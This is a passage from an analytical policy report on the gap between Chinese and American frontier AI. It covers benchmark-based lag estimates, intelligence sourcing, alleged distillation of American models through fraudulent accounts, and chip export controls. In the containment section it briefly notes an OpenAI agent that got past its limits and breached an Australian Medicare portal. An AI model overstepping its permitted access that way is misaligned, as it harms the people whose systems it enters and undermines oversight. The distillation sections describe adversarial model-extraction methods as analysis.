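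The choice of tests also explains how a Chinese newspaper and an American agency can describe similar models so differently. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of 3 percentage points on the three maths tests and the graduate science questions, but by an average of 35 points on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and a private test of abstract reasoning.

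### Where "seven months" came from

Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, spoke at the same House committee hearing as Kyle Chan on 16 April 2026. He wrote in his testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), that China's frontier AI is "generally considered to be about seven months behind America's".

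The footnote to that sentence cites one source, a note that Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI published on 2 January. According to its title, Chinese models have lagged by seven months "on average since 2023". Epoch combines many benchmarks into one index, and it had found gaps of four to fourteen months over those years. Mahmood presented one group's three-year average as a general opinion about the present. Mahmood also showed a more recent version of Epoch's chart, though, and wrote that the pattern had continued into early April.

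The Council on Foreign Relations also puts the American lead at seven months, very possibly from the same note. A reader who sees the figure in both places might well think that two groups of experts reached it independently.

Chan told the committee that the best Chinese models were behind by "several months or more". He showed a chart from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, but gave no exact figure. His phrase is less quotable than Mahmood's but probably better, because it is compatible with CAISI's estimates of eight months in May and six in July, and with most of CNAS's range of three to twelve months. The estimates had still not settled by late November, when Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might be up to nine months. They all support a lag of some months, but they are not precise enough to support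 a policy that would work with a seven-month lead and fail with a five-month one.

### Models that nobody has released

Nearly all these estimates compare models that laboratories have released or shown to testers. The real Chinese lag is the lag between released models, plus the time American laboratories hold back their best models, minus the time Chinese laboratories hold back theirs. If the lag between released models is eight months, and American laboratories hold back for five months and Chinese laboratories for one, the real lag is twelve months. If those two delays are reversed, it is four months.

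There is good evidence that American laboratories have unreleased models that are ahead of their public ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both found cryptographic weaknesses with models they had not released. It is harder to know how far Chinese laboratories' unreleased models are ahead of their public ones. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks, for safety tests, and a company whose share price depends on its scores has little reason to hide its best work. This suggests that the Chinese gap is usually small and that the real American lead is somewhat longer than the published one. But a Chinese laboratory could hold back a model at the state's request, and public tests would not reveal it. Secret intelligence could add most in such cases. American agencies also need to know how far American laboratories' unreleased models are ahead, which they can learn only from the companies themselves.

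### Counting chips and data centres

An agency that cannot test a model can at least estimate how much computing power its developer has. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*).

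Outsiders generally estimate a site's computing capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment. From the equipment, analysts work out how much heat the site can remove, and therefore roughly how much electricity it can use. They divide that power by what each chip needs, including its share of the cooling, to get the number of chips, then multiply by the speed of each chip.

Suppose a site can use 300 megawatts. It can run 200,000 chips if each needs 1.5 kilowatts, but only 120,000 if each needs 2.5 kilowatts. So the analyst has to know which chips are inside, and a photograph of the roof does not show that. Huawei's best chips do less computing per unit of electricity than Nvidia's, so anyone who assumed Nvidia chips at Horinger would have overestimated its computing power. An estimate based on the site's power capacity will also be too high if the building is half empty.

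Analysts can estimate Chinese laboratories' computing power from domestic chip production. Chan cites plans to make about 750,000 of Huawei's latest chips and 500,000 from another Chinese company, Cambricon, in 2026. Actual output depends on yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, which is a particular problem for Chinese factories. An analyst who assumes a yield of 60 per cent when it is 30 will count twice as many chips as there are. Factory figures also leave out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad, and Chan thinks both have probably helped Chinese laboratories to keep up.

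Even a perfect count of a laboratory's chips gives only an upper limit on what it could train. Chinese developers have worked hard to get more from fewer chips, so an analyst who assumes they use American methods will underestimate their models. The CIA made a similar mistake about the first Soviet bomb. Compute estimates are most useful for ruling things out. If China's largest sites are less than a tenth the size of the largest American one, a secret Chinese training run as large as the biggest American ones is very unlikely, unless the laboratory has found a way to spread it over many sites.

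### Papers, job notices and secret sources

DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories release detailed technical reports with their models, and Chan points to ideas in them that American researchers recognise as original. Chinese researchers also attend the main AI conferences in large numbers, and made up as much as half of those at one of them in 2022. Such a count shows how many capable people China has trained, but not what its best laboratory can do, partly because some of those people work in California.

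An analyst can learn from a technical report how many chips a laboratory used, which methods worked and roughly how much the training cost. But the laboratory decides what to include and may well omit the most valuable part. It is harder for a laboratory to be selective in job notices, because applicants need to understand them. A laboratory that suddenly advertises for engineers who can link tens of thousands of Huawei chips is probably planning a large training run on them, though an analyst can't tell from the notice whether anyone suitable applied.

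Human sources and intercepted messages can reveal what a laboratory hides, such as a failed training run, an unreleased model or an order from the government. The public has almost no way to judge how good American or British sources inside Chinese laboratories are, or whether there are any. Human sources can also mislead agencies. Before the Iraq war of 2003, American agencies relied heavily on an Iraqi defector known as Curveball for the claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. German intelligence handled him, the Americans had hardly any direct access to him, and he later admitted that he had lied. Even an honest source in an AI laboratory could repeat his employer's exaggerations.

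Agencies can often check a source on AI later, which is an advantage over the Curveball case. If someone inside a laboratory describes a model in March and the laboratory publishes it in June, analysts can compare the description with the published model and decide how far to trust the source's next report.

### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek published its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and claimed it was better than OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether frontier AI still needed so many expensive chips. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, and many American developers, said they were surprised.

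Agencies had less excuse for being surprised by DeepSeek's R1 model than it seemed, because they could have anticipated it from public information. OpenAI had shown a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek had let the public try a preview of R1 in November. In December, DeepSeek published V3, the model on which it built R1, with a technical report that gave the chip-hours for the final training run and a cost of about $5.6 million. DeepSeek stated in the report that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it for the cost of the whole project. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote at the end of January that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a lower cost, though not nearly as low as people had suggested. By this account, DeepSeek was about as advanced as anyone following released models would have expected a good Chinese laboratory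 to be.

The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece on a site where former intelligence officials often write, makes a similar complaint. The agencies' work is secret, so outsiders don't know what they had seen, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly been using DeepSeek's chatbot since autumn 2024. But senior officials' surprise suggests that no analyst had explained DeepSeek's significance to them. The piece lists public signs that analysts could have found. Chinese media had praised the company in 2023 and described its pursuit of AGI. Its home city, Hangzhou, was offering developers up to $34 million a year towards computing costs. SemiAnalysis, a private research firm, had written about the company several times.

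Some of these signs look stronger in hindsight. The piece also calls DeepSeek's new office "massive", but at 1,950 square metres it was only about as big as a small supermarket. Many Chinese start-ups had flattering press and help from their city, and policymakers would soon have stopped reading an analyst who raised the alarm about all of them. The November preview and the December report were much better evidence, because an engineer could check them.

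A contributor to The Cipher Brief argued that the National Intelligence Council should regularly assess which new technologies will matter, use companies' knowledge to do so, and present the results to Congress and the public every year. The contributor also argued that agencies should shift spies and satellites towards economic and technological subjects and make it easier for analysts to talk to American companies. An analyst who wanted to telephone an American engineer had to go through a slow approval process, because the agencies treated the call as intelligence collection.

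The last proposal would probably have helped most. In December 2024, an engineer from a frontier laboratory could have read the V3 report in an afternoon and explained to an analyst why it was plausible and which costs the $5.6 million figure excluded. But the engineer's employer also had an interest in what the analyst concluded.

### Hearing it from the companies

American laboratories know things that no agency can find out alone: how long each stage of training takes, which published methods work, and how good their own unreleased models are. They can also see which accounts in China are using their products and sometimes what for.

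AI companies also want things from the government. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". The same submission asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train models on copyrighted material. Six months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to show that the administration's policies were working, described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind". Both statements suited the interests of those making them, and neither gave a figure for the size of the gap.

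The risk grows when several people repeat such a claim. Suppose a laboratory tells an analyst that China is four months behind. The analyst puts this in an assessment but doesn't name the laboratory, because its information is confidential. A minister reads the assessment and says in a speech that China is only months behind. The laboratory then quotes the minister when it asks for public money. Another agency counts the speech and the laboratory's statement as two sources, a problem intelligence officers call circular reporting.

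An analyst who mistakes repeated reports for independent ones will become overconfident. If an analyst starts with even odds that a claim is true, and one good report should triple the odds, two independent reports would raise them to 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. If the second report only repeats the first, the odds should stay at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. After five repetitions, an analyst who hasn't noticed will think the claim is more than 99 per cent likely to be true.

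Mahmood's testimony contains a mild example of circular sourcing. To show that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's models, Mahmood cited a memo that OpenAI had sent to the committee and a conclusion from the committee's own 2025 report. The expert witness was repeating the committee's own material back to it. Members could notice this because Mahmood named the sources, but the listener in a secret briefing often cannot.

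Analysts can guard against this by recording where each claim first came from and counting it once. They can also ask a company for evidence that someone else can check. When Sam Altman warned officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", at least one of them looked further and decided it was a sales pitch. CAISI is a useful check on claims about released models, but it isn't fully independent, because it needs the companies' cooperation to test American models with their safeguards switched off, and its agreements with them are voluntary.

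### What Congress would have agencies count

Two senators, the Republican Jon Husted and the Democrat Mark Warner, have proposed a regular public count. Under the U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act*, the Secretaries of Commerce and State would report to Congress within 180 days of the bill becoming law and then every year for three years. They would consult the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of several other departments. The bill requires sixteen assessments, which cover:

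- **Chips and the means to make them:** the speed, cost and output of Chinese AI chips, the factories that make processors and memory, their machines and yields, and the software for designing chips.
- **Models:** size, training compute, benchmark scores, skill at hacking and biology, ability to speed up AI research, and a comparison with the best American models.
- **Compute:** the total in China, the holdings of the five best-equipped organisations, the sites of the main data centres, computing power used remotely, and smuggled chips.
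- **Money and research:** public funding, foreign investment, publications, patents, and methods of stealing foreign technology.
- **Use and rules:** humanoid robots, popular applications, Chinese AI regulation, efforts to shape international standards, and how well American export controls are working.

The report would be unclassified but could include a secret annex. Its public part would have to give the number of AI chips that leading Chinese firms made in the past year and expect to make in the next. That would improve on the Annual Threat Assessment, which gives no such figures. Outside experts could compare the figures with their own estimates and object if they looked wrong. The secretaries could still move awkward details into the annex to protect sources.

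The bill also requires the secretaries to prioritize components and technologies behind future AI systems, including those not yet deployed or disclosed. It does not require them to estimate the lead in months. That may be wise, because the figure depends heavily on the choice of tests, but officials would surely calculate one from the report anyway.

### Other countries' agencies

Agencies elsewhere have mostly published warnings about Chinese AI products rather than estimates of how advanced the laboratories are. In February 2025, South Korea's National Intelligence Service accused DeepSeek's app of collecting too much personal data. It also found that the app described kimchi as Korean when asked in Korean and as Chinese when asked in Chinese. The Czech cyber security agency warned against DeepSeek's products in July 2025, and the Czech government banned their use in the state administration.

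In November 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau tested five Chinese AI apps against fifteen measures of security. Alibaba's Tongyi failed eleven and DeepSeek failed eight. It is sensible to tell citizens this, but the results don't measure the American lead, because an app can send a user's data to Beijing however advanced its model is. The Japanese tests of GLM-5.3 are more useful for measuring that lead, and Japan has its own reasons to want an accurate answer.

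China's Ministry of State Security also publishes mainly advice. It uses its WeChat account to warn people who handle secrets not to paste them into AI tools, and in August 2025 it warned that a model could become noticeably more harmful if even 0.01 per cent of its training data was false text. The ministry can buy access to most American models through intermediaries and test them as CAISI tests Chinese ones, but it cannot download the best of them. To learn about unreleased work at OpenAI and Anthropic, it would need the same kinds of secret sources that the CIA needs in Hangzhou.

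## How much foreign progress comes from copying American models

A laboratory can learn from an American model without espionage by asking it questions, collecting the answers and training its own model on them, a technique known as distillation. In 2026, American companies, the White House, three security agencies and two House committees accused Chinese laboratories of doing this on a very large scale. There is fairly good evidence that they did, but much weaker evidence that their progress depends on it. Over the year, officials' claims grew faster than the published evidence.

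### How distillation works

A laboratory that wants its model to get better at repairing software can send a stronger model thousands of faulty programs, keep the repairs that work, and train its own model to reproduce them. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes several variations, in which a developer asks the stronger model to write out its reasoning step by step, remove errors from existing training data, or grade the weaker model's work.

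In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the weaker model learns from the probability that the stronger one gives to every possible next word. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that customers of OpenAI or Anthropic see only the finished text. They also cannot see the model's parameters, design or training software, so they can copy only how it behaves on the kinds of question they ask.

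Another model's answers are also of limited use in reinforcement learning, the stage of training behind many recent gains in reasoning, because the model being trained has to learn from its own attempts. It tries problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever worked. A model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from, but training it first on another model's answers, known as distillation, can get it started.

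If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 tries, it has only about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 tries. If distilled examples raise its success rate to one in 20, that chance rises to 96 per cent. A laboratory could get the same chance without copying by allowing about 3,300 tries, but that takes roughly 50 times as much computing. Distillation is therefore especially valuable to laboratories short of chips, as China's are.

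Most developers distil in some form. They shrink their own large models into cheaper ones, and OpenAI offers tools that let business customers train custom versions of its models. American laboratories also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines, a start-up, used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. That was legal because Moonshot publishes the model openly. But American companies' terms forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing models, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

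A request meant to help copy a model can look exactly like an ordinary one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, and a bank could have written the same thing. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts. Outsiders cannot check that judgement without the company's records.

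### From complaint to official finding

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that the company had partly trained the model on ChatGPT's answers, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). OpenAI made a broader complaint in a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride on the capabilities" of American laboratories and said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had been getting around its restrictions, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. Only OpenAI held the records linking those accounts to employees. OpenAI also said DeepSeek was using ChatGPT's answers to train R1's successor, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026).

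According to CNAS, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to draw out its model's reasoning, but did not publicly name the culprit. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It had also detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic told two senators in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks.

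Anthropic stated high confidence in its February attributions but did not publish the underlying records. It also claimed that the Chinese laboratories' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". It was much less able to know this, because it could see which answers left its servers but not what the laboratories did with them or how their models would have performed without them. Anthropic also used the claim to defend chip export controls, which it had long supported.

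Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the complaint official on 23 April. He wrote in a memo to federal agencies that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities "principally based in China", which used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* opened by saying he had accused "China-backed actors". This is a stronger claim than the memo's, since a company can be based in China without the state backing what it does.

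Kratsios made a weaker claim than Anthropic about how well distillation works. He wrote that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can look comparable on some benchmarks and cost far less. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) supports tough measures against the Chinese laboratories but acknowledges that the debate had so far relied for evidence on disclosures by the American companies that complained.

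In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA made a far stronger claim in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens (words or parts of words) in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this, which is a much weaker claim than saying it ordered the campaigns.

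The agencies inferred from the campaigns' "sheer scale" and sophistication that distillation was the core of the strategy. This inference is weak, because a company may do a lot of something cheap even if it helps only a little.

Some of the details also cannot be right as printed. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. At most three of the twelve were available when DeepSeek published R1, so at least nine could not have been used to train the original version. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek kept updating throughout 2025, and may have been careless about the dates.

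The agencies also say that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* concludes from the timing that Fable 5 "likely had no impact" on K3. The American restrictions on Fable 5 began on 12 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026), and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Moonshot may have collected many of Fable 5's answers too late to help much. The agencies may also have evidence that Lambert has not seen.

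Two House committees made the strongest claim about the effect of copying. The third finding of their joint report of 20 November, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, is that "Much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The committees had obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool. These companies use Chinese models and can explain why they chose them, but they are unlikely to know how the Chinese developers trained them. For that, the committees presumably relied on the American laboratories they consulted, the September warning and their classified briefings.

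The report has a classified annex, and its finding could be well founded if the annex contains evidence such as a Chinese laboratory's own comparison of models trained with and without answers from American models. More account records would strengthen a part of the case that was already strong. The White House, the agencies and the committees may all be basing their public statements mainly on what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google saw on their own servers, rather than on independent evidence.

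### What share copying could explain

Anthropic's counts allow a rough estimate of how much text the Chinese companies took from Claude. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens | Skills targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion | Reasoning as an agent, software engineering, long tasks |
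| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Coding as an agent, use of tools |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Agents, coding, data analysis, vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion | Reasoning, marking answers, politically safe replies |

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from SCSP, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, warns that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's counts. Those counts also leave out whatever Anthropic missed and anything taken from other American companies.

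DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly ordinary text. Even what Alibaba took would be at most about 5 per cent of that. But fine-tuning, which trains a model on high-quality examples of how to solve problems, needs much less text. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for this stage of R1, and MiniMax took at least 20 times as much from Claude. So Chinese companies could have got all their fine-tuning examples from American models, but hardly any of the text for the general training that comes before it.

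CNAS overstates what these figures show. It divides the February total among the three companies and concludes that each share would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". But DeepSeek's actual share was less than 1 per cent of the exchanges, which is smaller than that data set. Lambert thought that amount would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He thought Moonshot and MiniMax had taken enough to improve their models meaningfully, but doubted that distillation was crucial to Chinese laboratories' results in the later stages of training.

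CNAS also argues that capable firms in a fiercely competitive market would not put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help them. That is true, but even a slight improvement in their models may justify the effort. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges would have cost between $7 million and $18 million, a tiny part of its AI budget.

The best published evidence against heavy dependence on American models is an experiment that DeepSeek reported alongside R1 in January 2025. The company trained V3's base model, which had not been fine-tuned, by reinforcement learning alone, without example answers from any other model. The model's score on a school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The finished R1, which started from worked examples, reached 79.8 per cent. Other researchers have since repeated the method on smaller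 models.

In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra cites this experiment to argue that losing access to American models would not slow Chinese laboratories much. Millidge says the hard parts of reinforcement learning are building varied practice problems and marking answers reliably, which a laboratory has to do for itself. Millidge adds that China has plenty of experts who could write the first examples. Zyphra distils other companies' models too, so Millidge knows the technique well but also has some interest in defending it.

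The experiment has two limits. First, V3's training text came partly from the web, which contains many answers written by ChatGPT. Second, a computer can grade a mathematics answer instantly, but judging whether an AI agent has done a long office task well is much harder. The Chinese companies mostly used Claude for agents and coding, where good examples and a capable grader are more useful.

Chinese laboratories have also published methods that they could not have copied from a model's answers, which don't show how the model is designed. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress that distillation does "not fully explain" Chinese progress. He mentions DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reduces the computation needed to relate each part of a long text to the others. Z.ai has adopted it, and Moonshot has a different design that handles up to a million tokens at much lower cost. However, these methods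 mainly make models cheaper to run, so a laboratory could have developed them and still copied many of its model's skills.

Z.ai's results in hacking suggest that a model can outperform one it was distilled from. The three agencies say Z.ai had distilled GPT-5.5, among other models, by mid-2026. Yet the ExploitBench score Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3 in August was well above the one CAISI had measured for GPT-5.5. If the two scores are comparable, Z.ai either made substantial improvements of its own or distilled a model stronger than GPT-5.5.

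Copying probably saved Chinese laboratories time and computing power, especially when they moved into new areas such as AI agents, but they would probably have made most of their progress without it. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, and the classified annex could overturn it. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning makes up more of the training.

### The Chinese replies

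DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers of a paper on R1, published in Nature in September 2025, that the model had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3's training data probably included some AI-written text from the web. The denial is specific and fits the reinforcement-learning experiment, but it covers only one model and one American company. It does not address Anthropic's later allegations about Claude.

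Alibaba did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about Anthropic's letter. Beijing routinely rejects American accusations of technology theft, and Chinese critics have attacked the motive behind this one. A Fudan University commentary (2026) treats the Kratsios memo as a new round of technology controls "in the name of distillation" and attributes it to American unease about Chinese open models. The commentary may be right about the motive, but the motive doesn't affect whether the account records are genuine.

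Some Chinese experts have come close to confirming the practice. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan, said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation was widespread, according to CNAS. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* (2026) finds a deliberate effort in published Chinese research to distil the reasoning of frontier models, some of it by researchers linked to the military. This evidence is good reason to reject a blanket denial, but it does not show how much distillation improved the resulting models.

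### What the answer would change

Suppose Chinese laboratories now advance as fast as American ones, and American companies cut off their access to American models with nothing to replace it. If the Chinese laboratories owed a tenth of their progress to copying, they would fall about 1.2 months further behind in a year. That change would be too small to notice, since CAISI's own estimates of the lead differed by two months between May and July. If they owed half their progress to copying, they would fall six months further behind, and closing access would be one of the most effective ways to preserve the American lead.

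The real effect would be smaller in either case, because Chinese laboratories would look for substitutes. They could pay experts to write examples, use more computing power for reinforcement learning or distil each other's open-weight models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts only "a temporary setback for some labs", mostly the independent ones, since large companies such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

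A country can also depend heavily on American ideas without training its models on the outputs of American ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of computing power, developed many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models, and that laboratories with less can replicate them. Chinese researchers learn something valuable when they read that a method works, and banning accounts will not prevent that. If officials mistake this kind of imitation for distillation, they will expect too much from restricting access to American models.

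The best evidence would come from training the same large Chinese model twice, with and without American answers, but CNAS points out that analysts lack the necessary data and that such training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A smaller experiment is feasible because DeepSeek has published V3's base model. CAISI could fine-tune some copies on American answers and others on examples from Chinese models or human experts, then give them all the same reinforcement learning. The House finding would look much stronger if the copies trained on American answers stayed well ahead, and doubtful if all the copies ended up about equally good.

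Anthropic may already have useful evidence from the MiniMax campaign. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. Anthropic could publish which skills MiniMax asked about before and after the switch, without identifying any accounts. If MiniMax's next model improved mainly where the new Claude was better than the old one, copying would be the most likely cause.

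An overall comparison of Chinese and American models is less informative. CNAS says that Chinese models are closer to American ones at software engineering than at abstract puzzles. Copying could produce that pattern, but so could Chinese labs choosing to work on the skills that customers pay for.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in April, would require the government to identify the companies responsible for the copying within 180 days and to report to Congress every year for three years. Just Security expects these reports to cover how much each laboratory relies on distillation. For the findings to be useful, the government would have to publish both the number of questions each company asked American models and its estimate of how much the copying improved each company's own model.

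## Whether a lead can be protected by containment

Closing off American models is one way to slow Chinese laboratories. Since October 2022, the United States has also tried to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Chinese leaders call this containment. American officials usually avoid the word, which was the name of their policy towards the Soviet Union.

### From Kennan to the "high fence"

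George Kennan, an American diplomat, set out the original policy of containment in "The Sources of Soviet Conduct", which the journal Foreign Affairs published in July 1947 under the name "X". He called for "patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies". The United States would resist Soviet pressure wherever it appeared and otherwise wait. Kennan thought the Soviet system was so weak internally that ten or fifteen years of frustration might break it up or mellow it. He wrote little about technology, and he later complained that others had turned a political policy into a military one.

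Trade controls soon became part of containment. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up a committee in Paris, known as CoCom, to agree on lists of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. The lists covered weapons, nuclear materials and civilian goods with military uses. Any member could veto an exception, but each government enforced the lists under its own laws. As computers improved, the members raised the limit on the speed of computers that could be sold, so the Soviet bloc could buy machines some years out of date.

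Western export controls did not keep all restricted technology from the Soviet Union. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold it equipment for shaping submarine propellers. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had started to get quieter before the machines arrived. In 1981, Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer working for the French, revealed how systematically Soviet spies were collecting Western technology. Soviet computers still fell far behind, but the planned economy would probably have made and used them badly even without the controls.

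Until September 2022, American policy on chips for China aimed to keep the United States "a couple of generations ahead". That month Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said this was no longer enough and that in some technologies the country needed "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and of the tools for making them.

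Sullivan described the approach as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. But a government that wants the largest possible lead always has a reason to add another technology. Washington extended the controls to advanced memory chips in 2024 and to rented computing power in 2026. The controls also have no obvious end point. Kennan's policy could end when the Soviet Union changed, but a lead in AI needs protecting for as long as the rival keeps working.

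### Containing a state or a system

In AI safety research, "containment" instead means keeping an AI system within set limits, for example by running it on a computer with no internet connection. The OpenAI agent that breached an Australian Medicare portal had got past its limits. Chip controls on China could not have prevented that, because the agent was American.

Officials confuse two meanings of containment, keeping a technology from rivals and preventing it from doing harm, when they treat an export ban as a safety measure. Ratcliffe's comparison with nuclear weapons, made at about the time of the export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, makes this confusion more likely. Locking up a warhead keeps it from enemies and also reduces the chance of an accident, whereas a model kept from foreigners by an export ban can still do harm at home.

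*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, says that Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States can risk slowing its own AI development only if China slows too. On this view, containing China would allow time to learn how to contain AI. That would work only if American laboratories used the time for safety work rather than to get further ahead.

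### Chips

The chip rules changed twice in 2026, in opposite directions. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, loosened them with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had by default refused licences to sell China chips as good as Nvidia's H200, but they now decide case by case. The seller must show that American customers won't have to wait, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. China may receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers have received.

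Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told a congressional commission in April 2026 that, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, China had not bought any of the newly permitted chips (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). Lohn thinks Beijing is choosing to accept some of its chip shortage now so that Chinese chipmakers will have customers.

The rules became much stricter in November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import the best Nvidia chips could legally rent them in another country. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported that American officials began mapping these rentals in August, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign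 data centre that the supplier knows will provide a lot of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. Data centres that were already providing such companies with that much computing power have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

"A lot" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's units are its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for roughly 15,800 units. The limit is therefore about 760 H200s, far too few to train a frontier model. Data centres that work together as a single facility count as one, but a Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of twenty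 unconnected data centres. It could use them to serve customers, but not easily for one large training run, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Chips going to American companies there are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. The rule lets data centres keep serving Chinese companies that use the chips to recommend products or videos, but officials may find it hard to tell whether the same chips are training a chatbot.

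Smuggling is harder to measure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2.5 kilowatts, including cooling, that is 600,000 to a million chips. For comparison, Huawei and Cambricon planned to make about 1.25 million chips in 2026, most of them slower than the Nvidia chips.

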